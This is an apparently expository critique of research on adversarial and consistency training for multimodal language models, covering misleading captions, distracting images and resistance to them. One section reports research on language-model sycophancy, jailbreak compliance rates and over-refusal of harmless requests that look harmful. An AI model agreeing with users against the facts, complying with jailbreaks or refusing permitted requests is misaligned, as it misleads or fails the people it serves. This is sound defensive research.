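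VILLA raised the larger UNITER model's score from 74.0 to 74.9 on VQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, and from 62.8 to 65.7 on VCR, where a model has to choose both an answer about a scene and the reason for it. For these results, Gan and colleagues used adversarial training during both pre-training, the long first stage, and fine-tuning. When they used it only during fine-tuning, the smaller UNITER's average score across six tasks still rose from 78.1 to 78.9, compared with 79.2 when they used it in both stages.

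Perturbing both modalities added little to perturbing one. The smaller model scored 72.7 on VQA without VILLA, 73.5 with only the text perturbed, 73.5 with only the image perturbed and 73.6 with both. The KL penalty's share of the gain varied by task. On VQA, fine-tuning with FreeLB, which lacks the penalty, raised the score by 0.1 points, while fine-tuning with VILLA, which includes it, raised the score by 0.6. On VCR, the gains were 1.4 and 2.0.

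VILLA therefore already combined most of what Cai and colleagues use, including perturbed embeddings, a loss on the correct answer and a penalty for changed outputs. But Gan and colleagues wanted better answers to ordinary questions, which need both the image and the text, so they had no irrelevant modality to single out and perturb.

Cai and colleagues credit PTP, a method that Chen, Huang and Cheng published in 2023 for prompt tuning, which trains a short series of prompt embeddings instead of the whole model. As Cai and colleagues describe it, PTP applies PGD-style perturbations to the prompt embeddings to make training smoother and more stable. They extend this to image and text embeddings together. They cite neither FreeLB nor VILLA.

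*HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) tests FreeLB in a text-only system for a competition on separating an argument's logical form from its content. The version with FreeLB scored 57.53, the same as a version with a KL penalty and no gradient-based perturbation, so the team kept the KL penalty, which takes less compute, for its larger model. The tie raises the question of how much the perturbations add when a model already trains with a consistency loss, but it doesn't isolate their effect because the FreeLB version also had a different consistency term.

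### The algorithm line by line

For each image-heavy or text-heavy example, the algorithm perturbs the embeddings Z that enter the language model, after the projector has converted the image. The example settings that Cai and colleagues publish for LLaVA-1.5-7B are a bound ε of 0.001, a step size α of 0.1 and two steps.

1. Start: draw a small random number from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution for each coordinate of the embeddings. These numbers form the first perturbation, δ.
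2. Gradient: run the model on the perturbed embeddings, compute the cross-entropy loss on the correct answer, and find the gradient g of this loss with respect to δ.
3. Step: replace δ with δ + α × g.
4. Projection: clip every coordinate of δ to the range from −ε to ε.
5. Mask: multiply δ by a grid with ones for the irrelevant modality and zeros for the relevant one.

Projected gradient descent repeats the gradient calculation, update and projection for the chosen number of iterations. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, so only the perturbation changes.

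PGD perturbs the text embeddings in the earlier example with the photograph of a dog, and the image embeddings in the copper wire question, while the mask leaves the other modality unchanged. If the mask works by modality, PGD would also perturb the wording of the dog question and its options, which the model needs to answer. This is probably harmless as long as the bound is small enough to preserve the meaning of each word.

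PGD runs on both the clean examples and the copies with hand-made perturbations, so a photograph with a false caption also appears in a version where PGD has altered the caption's embeddings. The outer update then uses the clean and perturbed inputs together. The total loss combines the supervised loss L_sft, the loss L_adv on the correct answers for the PGD-perturbed inputs, and a consistency loss. Unlike FreeLB, the method trains only on the final perturbation.

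### Sign, unit length or raw gradient

The algorithm differs from standard PGD in two ways. It uses a mask, and its step uses the raw gradient instead of the gradient's sign. FreeLB and VILLA also don't use the sign, but they divide the gradient by its norm, so α still controls the step length.

| Method | What it perturbs | What ε limits | Each step adds | Steps in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
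| Mądry and colleagues | Pixels | Each pixel | α × sign of the gradient | 7 on CIFAR-10 |
| FreeLB | Word embeddings | Norm of the whole perturbation | α × gradient / its norm | 2 or 3 |
| VILLA | Image features or word embeddings | Norm of the whole perturbation | α × gradient / its norm | Usually 3 |
| Cai and colleagues | Embeddings of the irrelevant modality | Each coordinate | α × gradient | 2 for LLaVA-1.5-7B |

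The following example illustrates the effect on a single coordinate. Its numbers are calculated with the published ε and α and are not results from the paper. Suppose the coordinate starts at 0.0004.

- With a gradient of 0.02, the step adds 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. The coordinate reaches 0.0024, and the projection brings it back to the bound, 0.001.
- With a gradient of 0.00002, the step adds 0.000002. The coordinate moves to 0.000402 and would need 300 such steps to reach the bound.

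A sign step would add 0.1, a hundred times the bound, so it would take the coordinate to the bound in both cases. A step size that large would make no sense in the standard algorithm. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a step a quarter the size of the bound. In another experiment, they chose the sign because it makes the step size simpler to set. With a raw gradient, how far a coordinate moves also depends on the gradient's size, so the same α can produce large perturbations in one model and almost none in another.

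The size of the step also depends on how confident the model is. In the earlier example, the gradient on the "dog" logit was sixteen times as large for the copy with the false caption as for the clean photograph. Backpropagation carries these gradients to the embeddings, so if the network scaled both cases equally, the raw steps would differ by roughly the same factor. PGD would then make its largest perturbations on examples that the model gets wrong, and the perturbations would stay closer to their random starting points as the model improved. This may keep training stable, but the model would also train less on worst-case perturbations.

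### How far does the perturbation get from noise?

A rough calculation shows how large the gradient would have to be for PGD to make full use of its bound. These figures are also derived from the settings and do not appear in the paper. LLaVA-1.5-7B represents an image with 576 embeddings of 4,096 coordinates each, or 2,359,296 coordinates in all. For one step to move a coordinate by the full 0.001, its gradient has to be at least 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01 in size. If every coordinate had a gradient of exactly 0.01, the norm of the whole gradient would be

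0.01 × √2,359,296 = 0.01 × 1,536 ≈ 15.4

The typical coordinate would move by a tenth of the bound with a norm of 1.5, and by a hundredth with a norm of 0.15. Real gradients are uneven, so some coordinates could reach the bound while most hardly moved.

Cai and colleagues report no gradient norms, so we don't know how far the perturbation differs from its random start. A gradient norm of 15.4 is possible but requires a sensitive network. For a one-token answer, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits has a norm of at most √2, about 1.4, so the network would have to amplify it at least elevenfold on the way back to the image embeddings. For an example the model already answers with 95% confidence, the amplification would have to be more than 200-fold. If the program also averages the loss over a batch of eight before computing the gradient, each example's gradient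 shrinks by a factor of eight.

The size of the move matters because tiny changes add up over many coordinates. Suppose every coordinate has a gradient of 0.00002 and the loss is roughly linear within the bound. Pushing every coordinate by 0.001 in the harmful direction would raise the loss by about 0.047, nearly doubling the loss of 0.05 on the clean dog photograph. One raw step would raise it by only about 0.0001, so the model would effectively be training on random noise.

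The bound itself is not unusually small. A 30-token sentence in RoBERTa-large has 30,720 embedding coordinates, and a FreeLB bound of 0.2 spread evenly over them lets each change by about 0.0011. The comparison is loose because embedding scales differ between models, but it suggests that the doubt is about whether the steps reach the bound rather than about its size.

For LLaVA-1.5-13B, Cai and colleagues set ε to 0.0001 and kept α at 0.1. This model's embeddings have 5,120 coordinates, so a gradient norm of about 1.7 would be enough to move every image coordinate by the full bound. PGD may therefore come much closer to the bound in the larger model, though the bound is ten times smaller.

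The experiments compare PGD with training on random Gaussian noise, but the noise's standard deviation (σ = 0.05) is 50 times PGD's bound for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA and 500 times its bound for the 13-billion-parameter one. The two perturbations differ in size as well as direction, so the comparison can't show what the gradient contributes. A better control would start from the same random perturbation, apply the same bound and skip the gradient steps.

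It would also help to know how much the steps raise the loss. Zhu and colleagues measured something similar in fine-tuned RoBERTa models, using a 2,000-step search to find how far the loss could rise near examples that the models answered correctly. Searches from 100 random starts ended at almost the same value, which is good evidence that they had found the maximum. Comparing Cai's two steps with a long search like this would show how close those steps come to the worst case.

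### One step or five?

Cai and colleagues varied the number of steps from one to five and measured accuracy on the three visual benchmarks. Both LLaVA models were most accurate with two steps, at 66.82% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 68.37% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Four or five steps sometimes lowered accuracy slightly, especially in the larger model.

They attribute the decline to "over-perturbation" and to the difficulty of the optimisation. However, the projection after every step keeps each coordinate within ε, so more steps can only bring more coordinates closer to that bound. If one step already drove most coordinates to the bound, further steps would change little except where the gradient reversed direction. If the gradients are small, five steps move the perturbation about five times as far as one, so the number of steps would matter more.

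They conclude that a model's size affects its sensitivity to the perturbations. The test can't establish this because the larger model also had a bound ten times smaller, and either difference could explain why it reacted more to extra steps.

Accuracy on ordinary visual questions is also a limited guide to robustness. It shows whether adversarial training damages normal use, but PGD is supposed to help a model ignore irrelevant material, and the best number of steps for that could be different. The main results use the same 66.8% and 68.4% scores, so the reported gains on visual questions come from whichever of the five settings scored best on those benchmarks. This probably makes the gains look slightly larger than they are.

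The paper is inconsistent about the default number of steps. Its table of settings lists two for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but its analysis of compute use gives one as the default. The main scores match the two-step results, so two is the better guess for the LLaVA models.

### Removing the mask

To test the mask, Cai and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B without it, so PGD perturbed the image and text embeddings of every example. The table gives accuracy in percent, including on screenshots of mobile apps and text from scanned forms, which the training data did not contain.

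| Test | Before training | Trained without mask | Trained with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101, nothing added | 97.0 | 98.1 | 99.3 |
| Caltech-101, misleading description | 57.4 | 96.3 | 98.9 |
| Caltech-101, scanned-form text | 92.8 | 93.5 | 99.0 |
| OpenBookQA, random pixels | 62.4 | 79.5 | 81.8 |
| OpenBookQA, real photograph | 56.4 | 78.1 | 81.0 |
| OpenBookQA, app screenshot | 50.2 | 62.7 | 81.8 |
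| Ordinary visual questions | 63.8 | 61.5 | 66.8 |

Without the mask, the model still learned to resist the kinds of material in its training data. Its accuracy was only 2.6 points lower than with the mask when it was given a misleading description, and 2.9 points lower when it was given a real photograph. The losses were much larger on unfamiliar material. With screenshots, accuracy was 62.7%, compared with 81.8% with the mask and 50.2% before training. On ordinary visual questions, the model trained without the mask did worse than it had before any training.

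The masked score with screenshots is 81.8% in this comparison but 81.2% in two other tables. The higher figure matches the score with random pixels, so it may be a copying error. The 0.6-point difference hardly matters next to a gap of at least 18.5 points.

A model trained on the augmented set alone, with no PGD or consistency loss, scored 78.0% with screenshots and 65.6% on visual questions. The full method without its mask did worse than this simplest form of the training, so PGD without the mask appears to hurt performance.

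Cai and colleagues argue that the harm occurs because perturbing every embedding prevents the model from forming coherent representations across modalities. But perturbing the relevant modality is not always harmful. VILLA does so on visual questions, where both modalities matter, and its scores went up. This better outcome could be because VILLA perturbs only one modality at a time, controls the length of each step, or uses a very different model.

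The drop in visual-question accuracy also hints that the gradient steps have a real effect. Accuracy was 65.7% when the model was trained with random noise at σ = 0.05, but apparently fell to 61.5% when the same model was trained using PGD with a bound of 0.001. If the published bound applied in both PGD runs, a perturbation that was still mostly noise should not have reduced accuracy so much more than noise fifty times its size. The evidence is indirect because the PGD run without the mask also used a consistency loss, which the noise run did not.

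The ablation seems to change two things. The standard method apparently applies no PGD perturbation to the ordinary visual questions, since both modalities are relevant to them, but the run without the mask perturbs them along with everything else. Perturbing those questions may explain the fall in visual-question accuracy, and perturbing the relevant text in OpenBookQA and MMLU may explain the drop with screenshots, or both changes may contribute to both drops. Removing the mask only from the image-heavy and text-heavy examples, and leaving the visual questions unperturbed, would separate the two effects.

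## How does the consistency loss tie the perturbed answer to the clean one?

During training, the model answers each image-heavy or text-heavy question once with the clean input and again with versions perturbed by hand or by PGD. The consistency loss compares the probabilities from the clean run with those from each perturbed run, and increases as the two differ more. For example, it pushes the model to recognise a dog in a photograph with the same confidence whether or not a caption mentions a teapot.

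Cai and colleagues publish a weight for the consistency loss only for LLaVA-1.5-7B. That weight is 0.01, so the loss has very little influence compared with the correct labels.

### Two measures of disagreement

Let P be the model's probabilities in the clean run and Q its probabilities in the perturbed run. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) × ln(P(v) / Q(v))

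where the sum runs over every possible answer v. Each term is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, weighted by the clean probability. KL is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a false caption changes the model's answer about the dog photograph as follows. The last column is the average of the other two.

| Option | Clean | With false caption | Midpoint |
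|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.600 |
| Teapot | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.325 |
| Cat | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.040 |
| Bicycle | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.035 |

The four terms are 0.989, −0.124, −0.015 and −0.018, so the KL divergence is about 0.83. The drop in the probability of "dog" from 90% to 30% has the largest effect because "dog" was by far the most likely answer in the clean run.

KL depends on the order of the distributions. Swapping them here changes the value to 1.23 because the weights then come from the perturbed run, where "teapot" is the most likely answer. In the original order, KL grows without limit as the perturbed probability of "dog" approaches zero.

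The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares each distribution with their midpoint, M, and averages the results:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

In the example, the two KL values are 0.252 and 0.189, so JS is about 0.22. JS is the same in either order and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

### Lining up the two runs

A false caption makes the input longer, so the answer starts later in the perturbed sequence than in the clean one. The loss therefore counts positions from the start of the answer and compares the two predictions at each position. In both runs, the model receives the same preceding tokens of the correct answer. If it generated its own answers instead, they could differ in length or wording, and tokens at the same position might not correspond.

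With KL as the measure, the loss is

L_consistency = (1/L_A) × Σ KL(softmax(l_orig,i / τ) ‖ softmax(l_pert,i / τ))

Here L_A is the number of answer tokens, and l_orig,i and l_pert,i are the logits for answer token i in the clean and perturbed runs. Softmax turns logits into probabilities. Each comparison covers the model's whole vocabulary, not just the four options. JS can replace KL in the formula.

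The temperature τ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the top answer. Logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0 give the top answer a probability of 83% at a temperature of 1 and 58% at 2. A higher temperature therefore gives more weight to differences among the less likely answers. The published setting is 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Each clean question has three perturbed versions: the hand-perturbed copy, a PGD version of the clean input and a PGD version of the hand-perturbed copy. The loss compares the clean answer with the answers to all three. Ordinary visual questions have no perturbed versions, so the loss apparently doesn't apply to them.

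### The full objective

The complete training loss is

L_total = L_sft + L_adv + λ × L_consistency

L_sft is the cross-entropy loss on the training batch, and L_adv is the cross-entropy loss on the PGD-perturbed examples. The weight λ applies only to the consistency loss.

L_adv has no weight of its own, so adding it also changes the balance of tasks. If L_adv is averaged over the PGD-perturbed examples, it counts as much as L_sft but contains no ordinary visual questions. In a batch of twelve, the share of the total cross-entropy loss from ordinary visual questions would then fall from a third to a sixth. Training runs with and without PGD would therefore also differ in their mix of tasks.

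### How much can a weight of 0.01 do?

In the dog example, the cross-entropy loss on the perturbed copy is −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. A weight of 0.01 reduces the JS term to 0.0022, or 0.2% of the cross-entropy, and would reduce the KL term to 0.0083, or 0.7%. Even two completely different answers would produce a weighted JS term of only 0.007 per token.

The size of a loss can be misleading, because training follows its gradient. For the logits in the perturbed run, at a temperature of 1, the gradients of cross-entropy and KL are simple:

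- cross-entropy: Q minus the label (1 for "dog" and 0 for everything else)
- KL: Q minus P

On the "dog" logit, the label gradient is −0.70 and the KL gradient is −0.60, so the KL gradient is nearly as strong as the label gradient before weighting and less than 1% as strong afterwards. The JS gradient is −0.13 before weighting and about 0.2% as strong as the label gradient afterwards. The exact ratios also depend on how the program averages the consistency loss over a batch, which the paper doesn't specify.

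JS has even less influence when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose the model gives "dog" 97% in the clean run and "teapot" 97% in the perturbed run, with 1% for each of the other options. The gradient on the "dog" logit is 0.96 in size with KL but only 0.023 with JS. JS is already close to its maximum, so a small change in the logits hardly affects it. This happens when a model follows a false caption, which is when a correction would be most useful.

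In the ablation, adding the JS consistency loss raised InstructBLIP-13B's accuracy with false captions from 9.3% to 98.9%. A weight of 0.01 seems too small to explain that gain. That weight was published for a different model, so InstructBLIP may have been trained with a much larger one. Some other difference between the runs with and without the loss could also explain the gain.

### What agreement adds to a correct label

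The perturbed copy has the correct label, so cross-entropy alone trains the model to answer "dog". But cross-entropy depends only on the probability of "dog", so it is 0.11 whenever that probability is 90%, however the model divides the other 10%. Suppose the clean run gives teapot, cat and bicycle 5%, 3% and 2%, and the perturbed run gives them 1%, 1% and 8%. Both runs have the same cross-entropy, but the KL divergence between them is 0.09. The consistency loss therefore provides information about the whole distribution that the label doesn't.

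The consistency loss could help keep the model from learning to reject whichever option a false caption names. If the model gives "teapot" a 5% probability on the clean input, lowering that to zero whenever a caption mentions a teapot makes the perturbed answer differ from the clean one, which the loss penalises.

The two losses also favour different levels of confidence. Cross-entropy keeps falling until "dog" reaches 100%, while KL is lowest when "dog" has the same 90% as in the clean run. If the clean probabilities stay fixed, adding KL has the same effect on the perturbed copy as training it towards a blend of the label and the clean answer:

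target = (label + λ × P) / (1 + λ)

With a weight of 1, the target for "dog" would be 95%, but with a weight of 0.01 it is 99.9%, almost the same as the plain label. At that weight, the model would learn very little from the extra information in the clean distribution.

### When agreement is the wrong goal

The consistency loss can be zero even when both answers are wrong. If the model gives "cat" a 90% probability with and without the caption, and the correct answer is something else, only training on the label can correct the mistake. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) point out that consistency training could similarly make a language model consistently unsafe. They avoided this by training only on prompts where the model already behaved safely without the added text.

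Consistency is also harmful when the supposedly irrelevant input matters. If a photograph is too blurred to identify, for example, a true caption could supply the answer, but a model that has learned to give the same answer with any caption would ignore it. In ordinary use, the model has to work out which modality is irrelevant. Irpan and colleagues warn that models may learn to ignore too much, and say their own tests for this were not exhaustive.

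### Which answer moves?

The divergence between two answers shrinks when either one moves towards the other. A program can treat the clean probabilities as a fixed target (a stop-gradient), so that the loss changes only the perturbed answer. Without a stop-gradient, the loss also pulls the clean answer towards the perturbed one. Cai and colleagues don't say whether they use one, and their formulas don't include it, but their released code should show whether they do.

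The choice between KL and JS makes little difference at the published weight of 0.01. In the dog example, the KL gradient on the clean run's "dog" logit is +0.24, so training on KL would lower that logit. The label's gradient on the same logit is −0.10, which raises it. The published weight reduces the KL gradient to 0.0024, far too small to cancel the label's. Above a weight of about 0.4, KL would outweigh the label and make the model less sure of the dog in the clean photograph. For JS, this would happen above about 1.4. The choice could therefore matter for any model that Cai's group trained with a much larger weight.

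### Earlier penalties on changed answers

Penalties of this kind predate multimodal language models. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) searched for the small change to an input that most alters the model's output, then penalised the KL divergence between the outputs before and after the change. The method is "virtual" because the model's own prediction replaces the correct label. It therefore works on unlabelled data, and it reduced errors in image classifiers trained with few labelled images and many unlabelled ones.

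Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) gave a theoretical reason for such a penalty in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, which introduced a method called TRADES. They split a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed perturbation can push across the decision boundary, which changes the classifier's answer.

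TRADES reduces natural error with a cross-entropy loss on the clean input, and boundary error with the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed outputs. The weight on the KL term sets the balance between them. On CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 1 to 6 lowered accuracy on clean images from 88.6% to 84.9% but raised accuracy under a PGD attack from 49.1% to 56.6%.

*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2020) used a similar penalty to fine-tune language models. It perturbs the word embeddings and sums the KL divergences between the clean and perturbed predictions in both directions. A second penalty keeps each update close to the previous version of the model. The full method raised the accuracy of BERT-base by about one point on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

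These methods look for the perturbation that changes the output most, whereas Cai and colleagues look for the one that raises the loss on the correct answer. The two searches should give similar results when the model is right about the clean input. The more important difference is that the earlier methods put no label on the perturbed input, so the consistency penalty has to provide all the robustness. Cai and colleagues label every perturbed copy, as VILLA did, so a small weight on the consistency loss is less surprising. They cite none of these three methods.

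### Training a language model to ignore a user's opinion

Sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with the user, closely resembles the false-caption problem. Irpan and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from several datasets, including OpenBookQA, and added a statement that the user prefers a wrong option. They trained Google's Gemma and Gemini models to respond as they would without the statement, and tested the models on MMLU.

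Bias-augmented consistency training, which Chua and colleagues introduced, works on the model's written answers. Before training, the model answers the clean prompt. It is then trained to give that same answer when the prompt includes the user's opinion. The target is therefore fixed, whereas in the multimodal defence the clean probabilities change as the model learns.

Activation consistency training, which Irpan's group introduced, minimizes the squared distance between the model's internal activations for the two prompts, averaged over all layers and over the tokens at the end of the prompt that both versions share. A stop-gradient keeps the clean activations fixed. Before training, the group tested the idea by copying clean activations into Gemma 2 2B as it processed the prompt with the user's opinion. This raised the share of answers that avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%, while copying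 them at a single layer raised it only to 65%.

Matching written answers and matching activations reduced sycophancy about equally well. Matching written answers did not lower accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions, and it raised accuracy slightly in the two largest Gemma models. The methods differed more on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to comply with harmful requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with 5.7% of the harmful requests after training to match written answers, compared with 38.1% after training to match activations. But matching written answers also made the model answer fewer harmless requests that looked harmful, 75.5% compared with 88.3% for matching activations. The helpfulness tests included only requests of this kind, so the difference is probably smaller in ordinary use.

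The experiments also cast doubt on one argument for the multimodal loss. Cai and colleagues call the loss "an indirect but effective constraint" on the model's internal representations of image and text. But training Gemma 3 4B on matching answers moved its internal activations for the two prompts further apart. A model can thus learn to give the same answer without processing the two inputs in the same way. The Gemma result comes from a text-only task, however, and Cai and colleagues report no measurements of their own models' representations.

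After training on both written answers and the activation loss, Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with 6.6% of the harmful requests, about the same as after training on written answers alone. Irpan's group suspects that the gradient from the written answers overwhelmed the activation loss, which had a weight of only 0.0001, although that weight had worked well when the activation loss was used alone. The multimodal consistency loss is always used with another loss, so it could have the same problem at its weight of 0.01.

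### One changed word in a long answer

Averaging the KL over the answer's tokens can hide an important change in one of them. If one token in a twenty-token answer shifts as much as "dog" did in the example, the average KL is only 0.04. This hardly matters when the answer is a single letter, as it may be in the multiple-choice training data, but it would if the method were extended to captions or explanations.

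Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, address this problem in text summarisation. They split the summaries of a clean article and its perturbed version into segments at punctuation marks and represent each segment by its average internal activations. They then align segments with similar meanings, even if the order or number of segments has changed. The loss adds the average difference between matched segments to a smooth approximation of the largest difference, which keeps one badly changed segment from being averaged out. They train the models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns small additions to them, and they penalise large additions.

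The evidence that the segment method works better than comparing whole sequences is mixed. For BART-base, a small language model, the paper reports that perturbing CNN/DailyMail news articles lowered summary quality by an average of 0.12% with the segment method and 0.64% with SMART, an 81% smaller drop. But the segment method's results for the three types of perturbation average 0.26%, apparently because the 0.12% figure lets gains cancel losses. Using 0.26%, the drop is about 60% smaller than SMART's. SMART kept the meaning of the summaries slightly more stable on the same articles, while the segment method did so on XSum, another news dataset.

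The segment method did better than SMART when the test articles came from a new field. After training on CNN/DailyMail, BART-base had a combined instability score of 0.19 on biomedical articles with the segment method and 0.33 with SMART (lower is better). Li and colleagues have not tested the segment loss without the penalty on large additions, so either part could explain the improvement.

### KL or Jensen–Shannon?

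According to the main text of the multimodal paper, KL and JS lead to similar improvements, but according to its appendix, JS is "consistently" slightly better. The results support the main text. Cai and colleagues trained each of their six models with each divergence, without PGD, and tested each version under 14 conditions on the image and text tasks. The table shows the number of conditions in which each divergence gave the higher accuracy, and the overall accuracy on ordinary visual questions.

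| Model | JS higher | KL higher | Ties | Visual questions with KL | Visual questions with JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2 | 11 | 1 | 75.9 | 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8 | 3 | 3 | 80.6 | 80.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10 | 3 | 1 | 66.3 | 65.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 7 | 6 | 1 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 4 | 10 | 0 | 63.9 | 64.1 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 7 | 5 | 2 | 66.2 | 66.5 |
| Total | 38 | 38 | 8 | | |

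On the image and text tasks, JS and KL each win 38 times. JS does better on visual questions in four of the six models, but its average lead is less than 0.1 points. The 84 comparisons are not independent, because each group of 14 comes from the same pair of trained models. With only six pairs, and no figures for how much scores vary when training is repeated, even a slightly larger lead could be due to chance.

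One of the paper's summary tables makes JS look better than KL, apparently because of a copying error. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMLU, the detailed results give 52.0% for KL and 51.6% for JS, but the summary gives 51.1% for KL and 52.0% for JS. The summary's KL figures match those for training with no consistency loss, and its JS figures match the detailed results for KL.

It is also unclear which divergence the full method uses for each model. The settings for LLaVA-1.5-7B list JS, but the table of training times labels the full method as PGD with KL.

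Even a clear difference in results between KL and JS would be hard to interpret if both had the same weight. When two distributions are close, JS is about a quarter the size of KL, so replacing KL with JS also weakens the consistency loss. Cai's group doesn't report whether they adjusted the weight to compensate. A fairer test would tune the weight separately for each divergence and repeat the training several times.

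## Does the protection hold for disturbances and datasets not used in training?

The protection works well against unfamiliar disturbances on datasets used in training, but it is less reliable on new datasets. After the full training, a false caption no longer lowers LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on Mini-ImageNet. On photographs of food, which the fine-tuning data did not include, a false caption still lowers its accuracy by 23 points.

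Disturbances and datasets not used in training provide a stronger test, because a model can resist familiar disturbances just by learning to recognize them. If the false captions in training all resemble "This picture shows a teapot", the model may learn to discount sentences of that form and still be distracted by anything else. Familiar datasets also make the test easier, because the model is more confident in its answers and irrelevant text is less likely to change them.

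### Scanned forms, app screenshots and photographs of food

Cai and colleagues added snippets of text from FUNSD, a collection of noisy scanned forms, to image questions. They attached images from RICO, a collection of mobile app screenshots, to written questions. They also tested on two new datasets. Food-101 consists of photographs of dishes, and ARC-Challenge contains school science questions similar to those in OpenBookQA. They ran these tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, InstructBLIP-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

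The new disturbances closely resemble those used in training. Form text replaces an unrelated fact, a screenshot replaces an unrelated photograph, and neither supports a particular wrong answer. Good results here suggest that the model has learned more than the exact disturbances in its training data, but they are weaker evidence that the protection holds for very different material, such as several pages of search results.

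### Where PGD adds to augmentation

The table gives accuracy on written questions, first with random pixels and then with a screenshot.

| Model and dataset | Before training | Augmented set | Augmented set and PGD | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, OpenBookQA | 85.9 / 69.3 | 90.2 / 85.8 | 91.7 / 91.5 | 90.9 / 90.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMLU | 69.3 / 57.0 | 70.4 / 63.7 | 70.4 / 69.7 | 69.8 / 69.7 |
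| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ARC-Challenge | 85.6 / 79.6 | 82.9 / 80.2 | 85.0 / 81.2 | 84.1 / 82.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, OpenBookQA | 62.4 / 50.2 | 78.6 / 78.0 | 81.7 / 81.3 | 81.8 / 81.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MMLU | 46.3 / 44.8 | 51.1 / 50.6 | 50.6 / 51.3 | 51.5 / 51.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 53.4 / 51.8 | 55.7 / 53.8 | 57.9 / 57.4 | 62.8 / 62.6 |
| InstructBLIP-7B, OpenBookQA | 50.9 / 40.0 | 75.0 / 74.4 | 76.8 / 76.2 | 79.0 / 77.8 |
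| InstructBLIP-7B, MMLU | 35.3 / 34.9 | 50.0 / 49.2 | 49.3 / 49.3 | 50.2 / 49.2 |
| InstructBLIP-7B, ARC-Challenge | 33.7 / 36.5 | 27.3 / 30.7 | 50.1 / 44.5 | 57.6 / 57.0 |

Before training, each of the three models lost about twice as many points on OpenBookQA when shown a screenshot as when shown an unrelated photograph, perhaps because screenshots contain text.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B gives the best evidence that PGD adds resistance. On OpenBookQA with screenshots, it scored 69.3% before training, 85.8% after training on the augmented set and 91.5% with PGD added. The MMLU result is even clearer. PGD raised accuracy with screenshots from 63.7% to 69.7% but left accuracy with random pixels at 70.4%, so the whole gain came from resisting the screenshot.

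In the other two models, augmentation had already reduced the effect of a screenshot on OpenBookQA to 0.6 points. PGD then raised LLaVA's accuracy by 3.3 points with screenshots and by 3.1 with random pixels, so the model mostly got better at answering the questions.

Cai and colleagues say that adversarial training "consistently improves robustness" to new disturbances and datasets, and the direction of the results supports this. Across three models and six datasets, adding PGD to augmentation raised 17 of the 18 results with form text or screenshots and left one unchanged. The median gain was 1.4 points. The two largest gains, 29.4 and 13.8 points, both came from InstructBLIP on the new datasets.

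Adding the consistency loss to PGD made little difference on the four training datasets, with changes from a drop of 0.8 points to a gain of 1.6. On the new datasets, it raised all six results, by 0.5 to 12.5 points. The consistency loss may therefore help most on unfamiliar questions. However, LLaVA gained 5.2 points on ARC-Challenge with screenshots even though the published weight for its consistency loss is very small, so some of that gain may be variation between training runs.

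### False captions on photographs of food

Food-101 shows how closely the protection from augmentation is tied to the training datasets. The table gives accuracy with each kind of added text.

| Model and training | Nothing added | Unrelated fact | Misleading description | Scanned-form text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before training | 90.2 | 86.3 | 31.0 | 83.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, augmented set | 91.3 | 86.5 | 40.2 | 83.5 |
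| LLaVA-1.5-7B, full method | 92.1 | 89.7 | 69.0 | 89.5 |
| InstructBLIP-7B, before training | 67.9 | 20.1 | 18.7 | 48.0 |
| InstructBLIP-7B, augmented set | 55.5 | 41.4 | 38.4 | 56.5 |
| InstructBLIP-7B, full method | 95.6 | 89.8 | 93.7 | 88.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 97.1 | 96.8 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, augmented set | 97.1 | 96.6 | 94.1 | 96.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, full method | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.6 | 97.4 |

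The training included misleading descriptions, so tests that use them are new only in their photographs. After training on the augmented set, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 98.1% of Mini-ImageNet questions correctly when given a misleading description, but only 40.2% of Food-101 questions. With form text, augmentation raised LLaVA's accuracy from 88.9% to 98.0% on Mini-ImageNet but did not improve it on Food-101.

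The full method did better, scoring 69.0% with a misleading description, but this is still 23.1 points below the model's 92.1% with nothing added. In the same comparison, InstructBLIP dropped 1.9 points and Qwen did not drop.

LLaVA may be less confident in identifying the food photographs, so a false caption can still change its answer. Or it may have learned to ignore captions only when they accompany images like those it trained on. Comparing Food-101 and Mini-ImageNet photographs that the model recognises with equal confidence would help separate these explanations, but Cai and colleagues report only accuracy.

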